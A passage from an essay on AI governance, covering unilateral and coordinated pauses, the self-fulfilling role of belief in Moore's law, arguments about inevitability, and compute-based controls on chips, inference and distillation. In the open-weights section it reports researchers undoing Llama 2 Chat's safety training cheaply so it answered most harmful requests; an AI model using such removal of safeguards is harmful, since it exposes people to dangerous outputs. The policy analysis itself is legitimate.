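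The claim that the same AI will be built whatever anyone decides would be false if all the developers held back for ten years, or if every government kept the technology out of general use for that long. The exact period matters less than setting it in advance. To test the claim on earlier technologies, historians would have to judge each technology's value by what experts expected at the time, not by what we know now. Maas's cases would be a good place to start, since officials sometimes recorded what they hoped to gain from a weapon before they gave it up.

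The claim that full automation is inevitable should be tested separately on the choice between agents and tools. Suppose agents can do a whole job as well as a worker using AI tools, at half the cost. Barnett and colleagues should then expect agents to do most of that work in at least one large economy within, say, fifteen years. If law or custom kept people in most such jobs everywhere, their claim would be in serious doubt, even though someone had built the agents.

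Even a version of the claim that passed every historical test would describe a world where nobody could bind all the builders at once, and that could change. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and eventually every country joined. Substitutes were available, so the case is consistent with what Barnett and colleagues say about nuclear energy. But it shows that the technology does not fix how many parties can act together, and better ways of checking on one another could allow more of them to do so.

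### Stopping alone and stopping together

How much a pause achieves depends on who else is close. Suppose the leading developer stops for a time *d*, and the next one, which keeps going, is a time *g* behind. The first arrival of some dangerous capability then moves back by

> the smaller of *d* and *g*

If a developer with a two-month lead pauses for six months, it delays the technology by two months, and then its rival builds it first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, roughly estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

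| Who stops | Longest possible delay |
|---|---|
| One leading American company | A few months |
| All the American companies | 6 to 12 months |
| Every developer that could get there | As long as the agreement holds |

These are upper limits if rivals carry on at the same speed. Rivals might instead speed up to take the lead, or slow down because they had been copying the leader. A pause can also be useful without changing the date, for instance if it gives a company time to secure its models against theft.

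Anthropic tried pausing alone in late 2026, although no incident had forced it to. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and other projects.

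Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. But rivals can keep training during the delay, so it postpones dangerous capabilities by the full six weeks only if every rival is at least six weeks behind. If the closest rival is one week behind, the delay postpones them by one week.

Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that all AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated these rules with the AI Futures Project's model. In the simulation, the 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only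 slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares it to braking slightly when driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

Many people inside the companies see the problem the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together. Barnett and colleagues would recognise the pressure, but the signatories treat it as a reason to build institutions that could relieve it.

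Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how far those institutions should go. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing the development of AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland (2026), writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland therefore wants to pause research as soon as possible and negotiate, then resume as slowly as possible if China seems determined to race. If Amodei's own estimate of the lead is right, Lifland's arithmetic is hard to dispute, though it does not show that China would agree.

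OpenAI also says, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will have to pace it. Amodei's proposed waiting period for all AI companies is one way they could slow down together. It avoids the main weakness of a lone pause, because a company need not fear that a rival bound by the same rule will overtake it while it waits.

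That works only if someone can check that each company is keeping its new model out of its own research. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. If only American companies took part, they could delay dangerous capabilities by at most their lead over China, which is 6 to 12 months.

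## Does the belief that AI is inevitable change how it is governed?

A company deciding whether to pause has to guess what its rivals will do, so it matters what people in the industry expect. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a false belief that leads people to make it true. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts, which is what Kennedy wanted when he warned that there could be 25 nuclear powers.

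If belief works this way in AI, the Mechanize founders' argument that automation is coming anyway could help bring it about by persuading engineers and investors that they may as well take part.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a chemist at the chipmaker Fairchild, forecast that the number of components on the most economical chips would double every year until at least 1975. Chipmakers kept up a slower version of the trend for decades, which eventually made large AI models affordable to train.

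According to Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Intel used the forecast in Moore's law to coordinate the companies that supplied its materials and manufacturing equipment, because it could not keep up the pace without them. Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national, then international, roadmaps to guide the direction and pace of innovation.

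A roadmap that makes companies slightly more confident in one another can lead them to build the machines it predicts, as some invented figures show. A supplier can spend $400 million developing a machine for the next generation of chips. It will take in $600 million if three other suppliers also deliver on time, and nothing if any of them is late. The investment is worthwhile on average only if the chance of all three delivering on time is above two-thirds. If the supplier gives each an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all three is about 51 percent, which is too low to justify investing. If the roadmap raises that estimate to 90 percent each, the chance of all three is about 73 percent, and the supplier should invest.

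Carver Mead, whom Moore credits with naming Moore's law, thought the law held mainly because people believed in it. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) quotes his remark that the law is "about human belief" and not physics, since people work to bring about what they expect. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* likewise argues that nothing about the trend was inevitable.

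But physics and demand might have produced much the same trend even if nobody had believed in Moore's law. Smaller components are cheaper to make, and buyers wanted more of them. Mollick (2006) provides some of the best evidence for this view in *Establishing Moore's Law*, although he calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore's forecast for 1975 was quite accurate, yet Moore said of that time, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". If he was right, belief in the law can't explain its first and fastest decade.

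Moore's law was also less steady than it looks in hindsight. In 1975 Moore revised his forecast, predicting that growth would slow to a doubling every two years around 1980. He expected a new kind of memory chip to keep growth fast until then, but those chips failed because natural background radiation interfered with them, and growth slowed almost immediately. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the density of ordinary memory chips doubled about every 26 months. Mollick thinks foreign competition was critical to sustaining this pace in the early years, well before the American industry published its national roadmaps in the 1990s.

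The roadmaps may have had more effect later. A paper in the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes how leading-edge chip prices fell faster from the mid-1990s, and examines the institutions that made the technical gains possible. The timing fits the idea that coordination helped, but demand for personal computers was also growing quickly.

The effects of time and demand on costs are hard to separate. Under a rival rule called Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 30 percent, costs fall by 30 percent every two years. A chart of costs over time would look the same if costs fell only because time passed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on production,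 across many technologies. Both kinds of forecast were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, and Wright's law did only slightly better. So we can't tell from the cost curves alone whether progress would have slowed if people had bought fewer chips.

Belief in Moore's law therefore probably affected the pace of progress from the 1990s on, but it did not create the trend. Even a change of pace matters for AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe argues that breakthroughs in neural networks had to wait for cheap computing, and that once any PhD student could afford the experiments, someone was likely to make the breakthroughs. If he is right, the chip industry's roadmaps helped determine when modern AI became possible, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

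### Studies of inevitability talk

AI companies have no shared roadmap, and Fisher and Severini (2025) suggest in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI is inevitable affects them through rivalry instead. They compare the published arguments of "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with those of skeptics. Transformationalist thinking goes back at least to the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal production and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that runaway technological progress was inevitable, and ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines.

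Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. They also suspect that belief in AGI has influenced the evidence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. One of these surveys had a response rate of 31 percent, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. People who attend such conferences and answer such surveys are more likely than most to take AGI seriously. Skeptics have made poor forecasts too. Theodore Modis, for example, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

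The study shows that believers in AGI have a reason to race, but it does not measure whether that belief caused any company to spend more. Profits from today's models could explain much of the same investment. Companies race because they expect the winner to gain a lot, rather than simply because they think AGI is inevitable. A company that thought AGI would arrive whatever it did, and that coming second was just as good, could save its money. A belief can also spread because the evidence for it is improving, and the evidence for very capable AI has improved since the study appeared.

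Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, read three manifestos closely, one from each of three camps.

| Author of the manifesto | What it expects | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of human extinction | Superintelligence destroys humanity | An international "off switch" for AI development |
| Marc Andreessen, a technology investor | Markets and technology bring abundance | Freedom from regulation |
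| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms | AI entrenches existing inequality | Control by affected communities, including the right to refuse a technology |

A comparison of three texts examined how each describes the future, the social order, the role of science and people's power to change events. It found that all three treat the future as predetermined unless people adopt the author's solution.

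This stretches the word "determinism" too far. MIRI thinks that catastrophe is nearly certain if development continues, but also that governments could stop it. A doctor who tells a patient to have an operation or die is making the same kind of forecast, and nobody would call the doctor a determinist. It is fair, however, to criticize all three texts for narrowing the choices they present.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find similar assumptions in government policies, including a 2023 American executive order that used the amount of computing power as a trigger for regulation. They acknowledge not knowing how such ideas reach policymakers. An official may have read a manifesto, heard from a lobbyist or reached the same view independently. Officials can also decide on a policy first and call it inevitable afterwards, because that makes opponents look unrealistic.

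Analysing texts can show which assumptions a policy relies on, which options its writers never mention, and when a phrase first appears. It can't show that the writers believed what they wrote, or that they would have chosen differently without the idea that AI is inevitable. For that, a researcher would need interviews, successive drafts of a law, or a comparison between officials who heard the argument and similar officials who didn't. Lawmaking sometimes leaves useful records. For example, Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, and a researcher could trace which of them led to changes in the final text.

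Bareis and Katzenbach examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany in 2022. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they had different cultural, political and economic aims for it. This suggests that a government that thinks AI is certain to come still has to decide who should own it and what it is for.

### Dafoe's reply

Many critics say that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history should not have "a naive model of what's possible". He argues that in some situations the system fully counteracts people's efforts, so campaigners do better to work where a change will last.

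People may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which people could have invented before the car. Work on AI safety rests on the same hope of having protections ready in time. Dafoe warns that changing the order is difficult, because someone has to identify two workable paths, foresee where each would lead, and find one that others are not already pursuing.

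Dafoe is right that false hope wastes effort, but people can also be too pessimistic, and that mistake is harder to correct. Campaigners who try to stop a technology and fail learn that it was hard to stop, while those who never try because they think it is inevitable don't learn whether they could have stopped it, and its arrival seems to prove them right. A realistic account of what can change therefore has to include the effect of people's expectations.

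### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Engineers and executives often justify their work by arguing that the technology is inevitable. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams used the story against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, because utilitarianism seems to imply that George obviously ought to accept.

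The argument starts from the factual claim that the result would be about the same without me. This is rarely exactly true. An engineer who shortens a two-year project by 0.1 percent causes it to finish about 18 hours sooner. Whether that matters depends on what the system could do and whether anyone would use those hours to make it safer. A person with rare skills may make a difference of months, and someone who can veto a release may make a larger one.

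Even if the claim is true, it does not settle who is responsible. A getaway driver is still responsible for helping with a robbery even if the robbers had another driver waiting. The other driver's availability changes how much good refusing would have done, but not what the getaway driver did. Utilitarians will give this distinction less weight than most people, though they too should ask what would happen if several people refused.

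Suppose a project needs five engineers and ten qualified people are willing to join. If one refuses, someone else can take the place, but if six refuse, the project can't go ahead. Each of the ten can correctly say that their own refusal would change nothing, but only because enough of the others are willing. If the others are willing because they have all accepted this same argument, the argument is self-fulfilling. An open letter or a professional code can help by letting people refuse on condition that others do.

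Companies often add that they would build the technology more safely than their rivals. This is a better argument because it gives a reason to take part, not just an excuse. But it leaves out how an extra competitor affects everyone else. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent if a careful company stays out. If it joins, the race speeds up, and the chance becomes 9 percent if the careful company wins and 12 percent if a rival does. With even odds of winning, the overall risk is 10.5 percent, so joining has made things worse even though the company is safer than its rivals. With a 70 percent chance of winning, the risk would be 9.9 percent, and joining would help very slightly. The argument therefore depends on estimates of these numbers, and the company has an obvious interest in estimates that favor joining.

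### China's "new quality productive forces"

China's Communist Party teaches a theory close to Cohen's, in which productive forces determine the relations of production, which in turn affect them. In 1988, Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, called science and technology the primary productive force.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in September 2023. In a speech to the Politburo the following January, he defined them as advanced productive forces led by innovation. Their main sign is a large rise in total factor productivity, roughly the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Xi said relations of production had to suit these forces, and called for reforms to education, research, markets and pay. The Party's Central Committee adopted this as policy in July 2024.

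Party theorists apply the doctrine to AI through Marx's three elements of production: workers, the instruments they use and the materials they work on. AI systems and robots are new instruments, data is a new material, and people trained to use both are a new kind of worker. In August 2025 China's cabinet published its "AI Plus" plan, promising a leap in productive forces and deep changes in relations of production. It sets targets for the adoption of new smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets could work like a chip roadmap, since a company that expects its customers and suppliers to adopt AI has more reason to adopt it too.

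In December 2022 China's government proposed separate rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it, so that companies could trade data without first settling who owned it outright. This is an example of new relations of production in Cohen's sense, because it changes who has effective power over data, a productive force.

Cohen, though, used the theory to explain why institutions come to suit technology, while Chinese officials also treat it as an instruction to make institutions suit technology. If they succeed, the match will be partly a result of their belief in the theory, so it will be weak evidence that the theory holds elsewhere. It would be stronger evidence if governments without this doctrine made the same reforms for the sake of growth. The Party also decides which relations of production are suitable, and it does not treat its own leadership as something that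 might have to change. For example, it is hard to explain its controls on what chatbots may say about politics as meeting the needs of production.

Some Marxists reject the priority of productive forces altogether. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's supporters accused Deng and others of holding a "theory of productive forces" and using economic growth as an excuse to neglect class struggle. In Italy, Raniero Panzieri argued in 1961 that capitalists build their control over workers into machines, so a socialist state that takes over the machines also inherits that control. Marx gives some support to Panzieri's view in *Capital*, where he says one could write a history of the inventions that gave employers weapons against workers' revolts.

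Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, makes a related argument about AI. He thinks socialists often mistake it for a neutral tool that needs only a better owner or better goals, because people discover what they value partly by using and changing technology. If he is right, a society can't first let companies or planners develop AI and then decide democratically what to do with it. Morozov is criticizing socialist thinking in general, but his argument also applies to a doctrine that promotes AI first and adjusts institutions to suit it.

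Delivery apps illustrate the critics' point. If the state bought a platform whose software sets couriers punishing deadlines, the couriers would be no better off until someone rewrote the software. Chinese regulators told platforms in 2021 to relax such deadlines, so they recognise that design matters. But they were correcting systems that companies had already built, while Panzieri and Morozov would want workers and users involved in the design from the beginning.

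The Party's defenders can cite the result when Mao put relations of production first. In 1958 he moved the peasants into huge communes, expecting collective organisation to increase production dramatically. Harvests fell, the state kept taking grain, and tens of millions of people starved. That experience explains much of Deng's insistence on growth. It is a strong argument against reorganising an economy by command, but a much weaker one against giving workers a say in the design of their tools, as the union at Kongsberg did while its factory kept producing weapons.

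## Do the physical features of AI favour some forms of control over others?

Panzieri thought that employers build their control over workers into machines. Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" applied a similar idea to bridges, reactors and bombs, and described several ways an object can be political.

- Its makers may have designed a political aim into it, when another design would have done the same job without that effect.
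- It may require a particular political arrangement, as Winner thought the atomic bomb did.
- It may merely be compatible with an arrangement. Supporters of solar power often say that it suits a decentralised society, since a household can own its panels, but a large utility can own a field of them too.

Winner also asked how far a requirement extends beyond the technology itself. A ship at sea may need a captain whom everyone obeys, but the country that owns it can still hold free elections.

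### Low bridges

Winner's best-known example of an aim built into a design comes from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who built roads and parks around New York from the 1920s. According to Caro, Moses told his engineers to make the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses. Winner saw the low bridges as a way to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach, a new public park.

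*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traced the story to two interviews Caro held decades later, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. American parkways almost always excluded buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have let buses onto his. People without cars could also reach the Long Island beaches by train or by ordinary roads. Moses did block a railway branch to Jones Beach, though, and in 1951 he told the mayor that an 80-cent fare was driving poorer families to crowded Coney Island.

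Joerges probably goes too far in dismissing the case against the bridges. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, measured 20 of the original bridges on one of Moses's parkways and found them substantially lower than 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses may well have wanted to keep buses out permanently, but the ban, the fare and the missing railway branch already kept many people away. The bridges would have mattered most if a later government had lifted the ban, because buses still could not have got through until it rebuilt them.

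### Plutonium and the police

Winner's worry about nuclear power was plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. A plant can extract it from used fuel and recycle it, but a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. Winner cited a 1975 article by Russell Ayres, who predicted that widespread recycling would lead governments to rely on background checks, wiretaps and informers, and that almost any search would seem justified after a theft.

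About thirty countries now have nuclear power stations, and there is little sign that reactors made them more authoritarian. Spain opened its first under Franco in 1968, and South Korea did so under Park Chung Hee in 1978. Both became democracies while running reactors, and South Korea built most of its reactors after that. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and has recycled plutonium on an industrial scale for decades.

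There were smaller effects. Britain passed a law in 1976 that extended the right of its nuclear police to carry guns, and the French government launched its main reactor programme in 1974 without a vote in parliament. The hardest test of Ayres's prediction would be a theft of enough plutonium for a bomb, and none is known to have happened. The United States also gave up commercial plutonium recycling in the 1970s, so the situation he described never arose there.

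Nuclear plants seem to require guards, vetting and secrecy on site. But even atomic bombs have not required countries to impose the same discipline on the rest of society, since the United States, Britain, France, India and Israel all have them and hold competitive elections.

Training frontier AI requires tight security and a large, well-coordinated staff, whether a company, a ministry or an international laboratory does it. An open-weight model is compatible with dispersed control because many people can run it, but a dictatorship can run it too. Developers can also build a political aim into AI, for example by training a chatbot to refuse to discuss certain subjects.

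One proposal for chips closely resembles the bridges. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses chips with physical limits on how fast they can exchange data with one another. A customer could use a few of them freely but could not join thousands together to train a large model. Whether such a limit is a good idea depends on who sets it and how hard it would be to remove if it proved a mistake.

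### Why governments look to chips

Anyone with access to a trained model, data or code can copy it, but each chip has to be manufactured. The standard analysis of why this makes compute useful for governing AI is by Sastry and colleagues, who identified four relevant properties.

1. Detectability: a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, usually at one site.
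2. Excludability: a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip, or a government can stop it at the border.
3. Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure how fast they work.
4. Concentrated supply: very few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them.

The 2023 American executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a developer gets about 30 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a developer would need about 39,000 H100s to reach the threshold in 100 days. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's new chips in 2022 were the data-centre kind used for AI, so a government could watch these closely and leave almost everyone else's computers alone.

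The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrower than the one for nuclear equipment. Sastry and colleagues note that each item of dual-use equipment on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

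The comparison with uranium is limited because a developer that has trained one model can make a thousand copies at almost no cost, whereas a country that wants twice as much enriched uranium has to enrich twice as much. Controls on chips therefore work best before training finishes.

Since 2024 the law has changed more than the supply chain. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, while the EU's AI Act still uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Google and Amazon now deploy large numbers of AI chips they designed themselves. This makes the industry less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on TSMC, which makes those chips too.

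### Counting cooling towers

Outsiders can now test how detectable AI data centres are. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They bought satellite images, counted the cooling units on the roofs and calculated the power supply from how much heat these units could remove. They then used sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI, and judged that others were in operation because their fans were blurred in the images.

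Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the working buildings at the Horinger site in China have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, and that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far. This makes Horinger one of China's largest AI data centres, with about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A project the size of Horinger is hard to hide and almost impossible for a small group to pay for.

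But the plausible range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so an inspector using the same methods could be wrong by a factor of about two. That accuracy would be enough to distinguish Horinger from Colossus 2, but not to enforce a treaty that limited each side to 80,000 H100s. Inspectors also cannot tell from a cooling tower what the chips are computing.

It has also proved harder to stop a country from using chips than to stop chips from being delivered to it. Chinese companies rent computing power in foreign data centres, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China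 uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Regulators can therefore reach the chips, but they need such a rule to find out who is using them.

### Cheaper training

A government can use chips to control an AI capability only while that capability needs a lot of them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls by about three-quarters each year as algorithms and hardware improve. If that continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years and about $100,000 in five.

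A fixed compute threshold would miss a training run that used less compute, even if the model was just as dangerous. Lowering the threshold each year would catch such runs for a while, but would also cover universities and small companies. Sastry and colleagues expected compute controls to become less effective in this way. They recommend using the most powerful computers, which can be governed, to develop early defences against what people will later be able to do with ordinary ones.

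The most capable models still need the largest clusters, because their developers use the compute they save to make the models better. Control over chips can therefore determine who gets a capability first and how long they alone have it, but probably not who has it ten years later.

### More computation at run time

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, for example by trying many solutions and checking them. The technical name for running a trained model is inference. Ord offers a rough rule for comparing this with training, in which each power of ten counts as one step:

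> effective steps = steps of training + 0.7 × steps of extra inference

Take a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below either threshold.

| Computation per answer | Performs roughly like a model trained with |
|---|---|
| Normal | 10²⁴ operations |
| 100 times normal | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times normal | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 times normal | 6 × 10²⁶ |

With 100 times the usual computation, this model would match some models above the European threshold, and with 1,000 times it would match some above the old American one. Ord cautions that the gains vary by task. They are largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop helping beyond a certain point.

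This weakens training thresholds but does not make chips less important. In Ord's simplified arithmetic, a model with 10¹² parameters that learns from 10¹³ pieces of text takes 10²⁵ units of computation to train, and an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵. An answer that uses 10,000 times as much computation takes 10¹⁹. A small group could afford a thousand such answers, which would need only a thousandth of the computation used in training. A company that sold a million of them would use as much computation as it had used to train the model.

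Extra inference helps people who want to solve a few valuable problems get around controls on chips, but anyone who wants to use AI on a large scale still needs a great many chips. Ord infers that if most of the cost came from running the model, stolen weights would be worth less to a thief and open weights less to their users. But inference is easier to spread across several sites than training is, so governments would learn less by watching the biggest sites.

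Ord wrote after reports that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Developers have kept investing in pretraining as well as inference, so regulators have to consider both.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests counting all the computation used to develop and run a model, and making cloud companies responsible for noticing when a customer passes a limit. It acknowledges that this would be more intrusive, because someone would have to find out what the customer was doing. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training thresholds should remain a first filter and that separate rules should apply to models while they run.

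AI comes closest to Winner's argument about plutonium when controlling it requires watching how people use it. Ord points out that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, whereas a limit on inference depends on how people use them. If a modest model becomes dangerous only when someone applies a lot of computing power to a harmful problem, officials have a reason to monitor what people ask it. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing from controls and designing methods that let a regulator check whether a computation followed the rules without seeing its contents. These measures could make much of the surveillance unnecessary, but only if the government wanted to limit it.

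### Distillation and open weights

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a developer reproduce some of the stronger model's capability in a model that is cheaper to build or run.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play Go, is a clear example of distillation. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program looked many moves ahead, and DeepMind trained the network to predict what the slower combination of the two would choose. After 40 days of this training, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. Distillation had made professional-level play possible with little computation per move, though much of the full system's strength still depended on search.

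Distillation also works between different language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large reasoning model, R1. The smallest could run on a laptop. OpenAI said that month that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

A government that controls chips can keep a rival from repeating the original training run, but it cannot easily stop the rival from learning from the model's outputs. The company that owns the stronger model has more influence over this. It can limit each customer's use, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, although each measure also makes the product less useful to honest customers. A company that wants many paying users has to show its model's outputs to many people, including some who may copy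 them.

Open weights remove this obstacle, because anyone can run the model as much as they like. They also let users remove safeguards. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers used one chip and $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had published. The model then answered most harmful requests, although Meta had spent heavily on testing it for safety.

Chip controls have little effect on someone who runs one copy of an open-weight model, but they matter more to someone who wants to run 100,000 copies or use thousands of times the usual computation on every answer. Publishing a model's weights therefore spreads control over small-scale uses much more than over large-scale ones. The worst case would be a published model that helped someone design a pathogen, since one successful use might be enough to cause severe harm.

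### Policy changes the chips

Governments regulate existing chips, and they also influence which chips get made, who makes them and how developers use them.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If it had only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

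The restrictions have changed how Huawei designs its hardware. Each of its 2025 chips used two large pieces of silicon, and TSMC reportedly made many of these pieces. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two much smaller ones, probably because its Chinese manufacturer produces more defects and a defect in a small piece wastes less silicon. Huawei sells one version with slower, more plentiful memory for reading a user's prompt. It saves the scarce, faster memory for another version that suits writing the answer. It also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them together. One of its systems has 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

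Chinese designers made sensible choices in building these machines under constraints set by American and allied officials. An engineer who examined the machines without knowing about the export controls might conclude that the designers simply preferred small chips in large groups.

Developers have adapted their models too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, and links these changes to more efficient training methods and the growth of open-weight models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If scarcity leads Chinese companies to build efficient models and publish them, a policy meant to concentrate control of AI has also helped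 to spread it.

The US government could close much of China's gap in AI computing power by loosening its export controls on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The Council uses this to argue for keeping the controls, but it is equally good evidence that the size of China's disadvantage depends on a decision the US government can reverse.

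Using this control may also weaken it. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would strengthen its reasons to build a supply chain without American involvement, and that two separate supply chains would make AI harder to govern through compute. The process is slow, as Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to catch up before 2030. But Huawei would have had much less reason to start building an alternative if it could have kept buying from TSMC.

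Even the original concentration owed a lot to governments. Taiwan's government supplied about half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987. American national laboratories did some of the early research behind ASML's machines, and the US government allowed ASML, a Dutch company, to take part. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has since kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China.

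### If governments dropped their policies

The physical features of AI favour large organisations at the frontier and make it hard for anyone to keep control of older models once copies have spread. Large AI systems run on physical machines that use power and give off heat, and serving millions of users takes a great many chips, but people can copy a trained model almost for free. These features would remain even if every government ended its export controls, chip subsidies and training thresholds, and they should last as long as AI runs on anything like today's hardware.

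High costs would also keep the number of leading chipmakers small, since a competitor to ASML would need decades of work and billions of dollars. But nothing about silicon requires there to be exactly one company like ASML, or requires it to be in a country allied with the United States. Huawei's position would start to change as soon as it could buy better memory and manufacturing.

The need to train advanced AI at one large site may not last. Today, chips in a training run have to exchange so much data that distance slows them down. If engineers found an efficient way to train across many small sites, satellite images would become much less useful for finding them. The total number of chips might stay the same, however, and governments could still count chips as they left the factory.

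The lasting features therefore support a soft version of the shaping claim. They make it much easier to control who trains the largest models than who uses last year's models, but they do little to settle who should hold that control or how they should use it. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, but the US Department of Energy has run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for decades, and it could own a training cluster too. A register of every advanced chip could help an elected government enforce a safety law, or help a dictator make sure nobody else has a powerful model.

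## Would AI that replaces workers weaken the institutions that rest on them?

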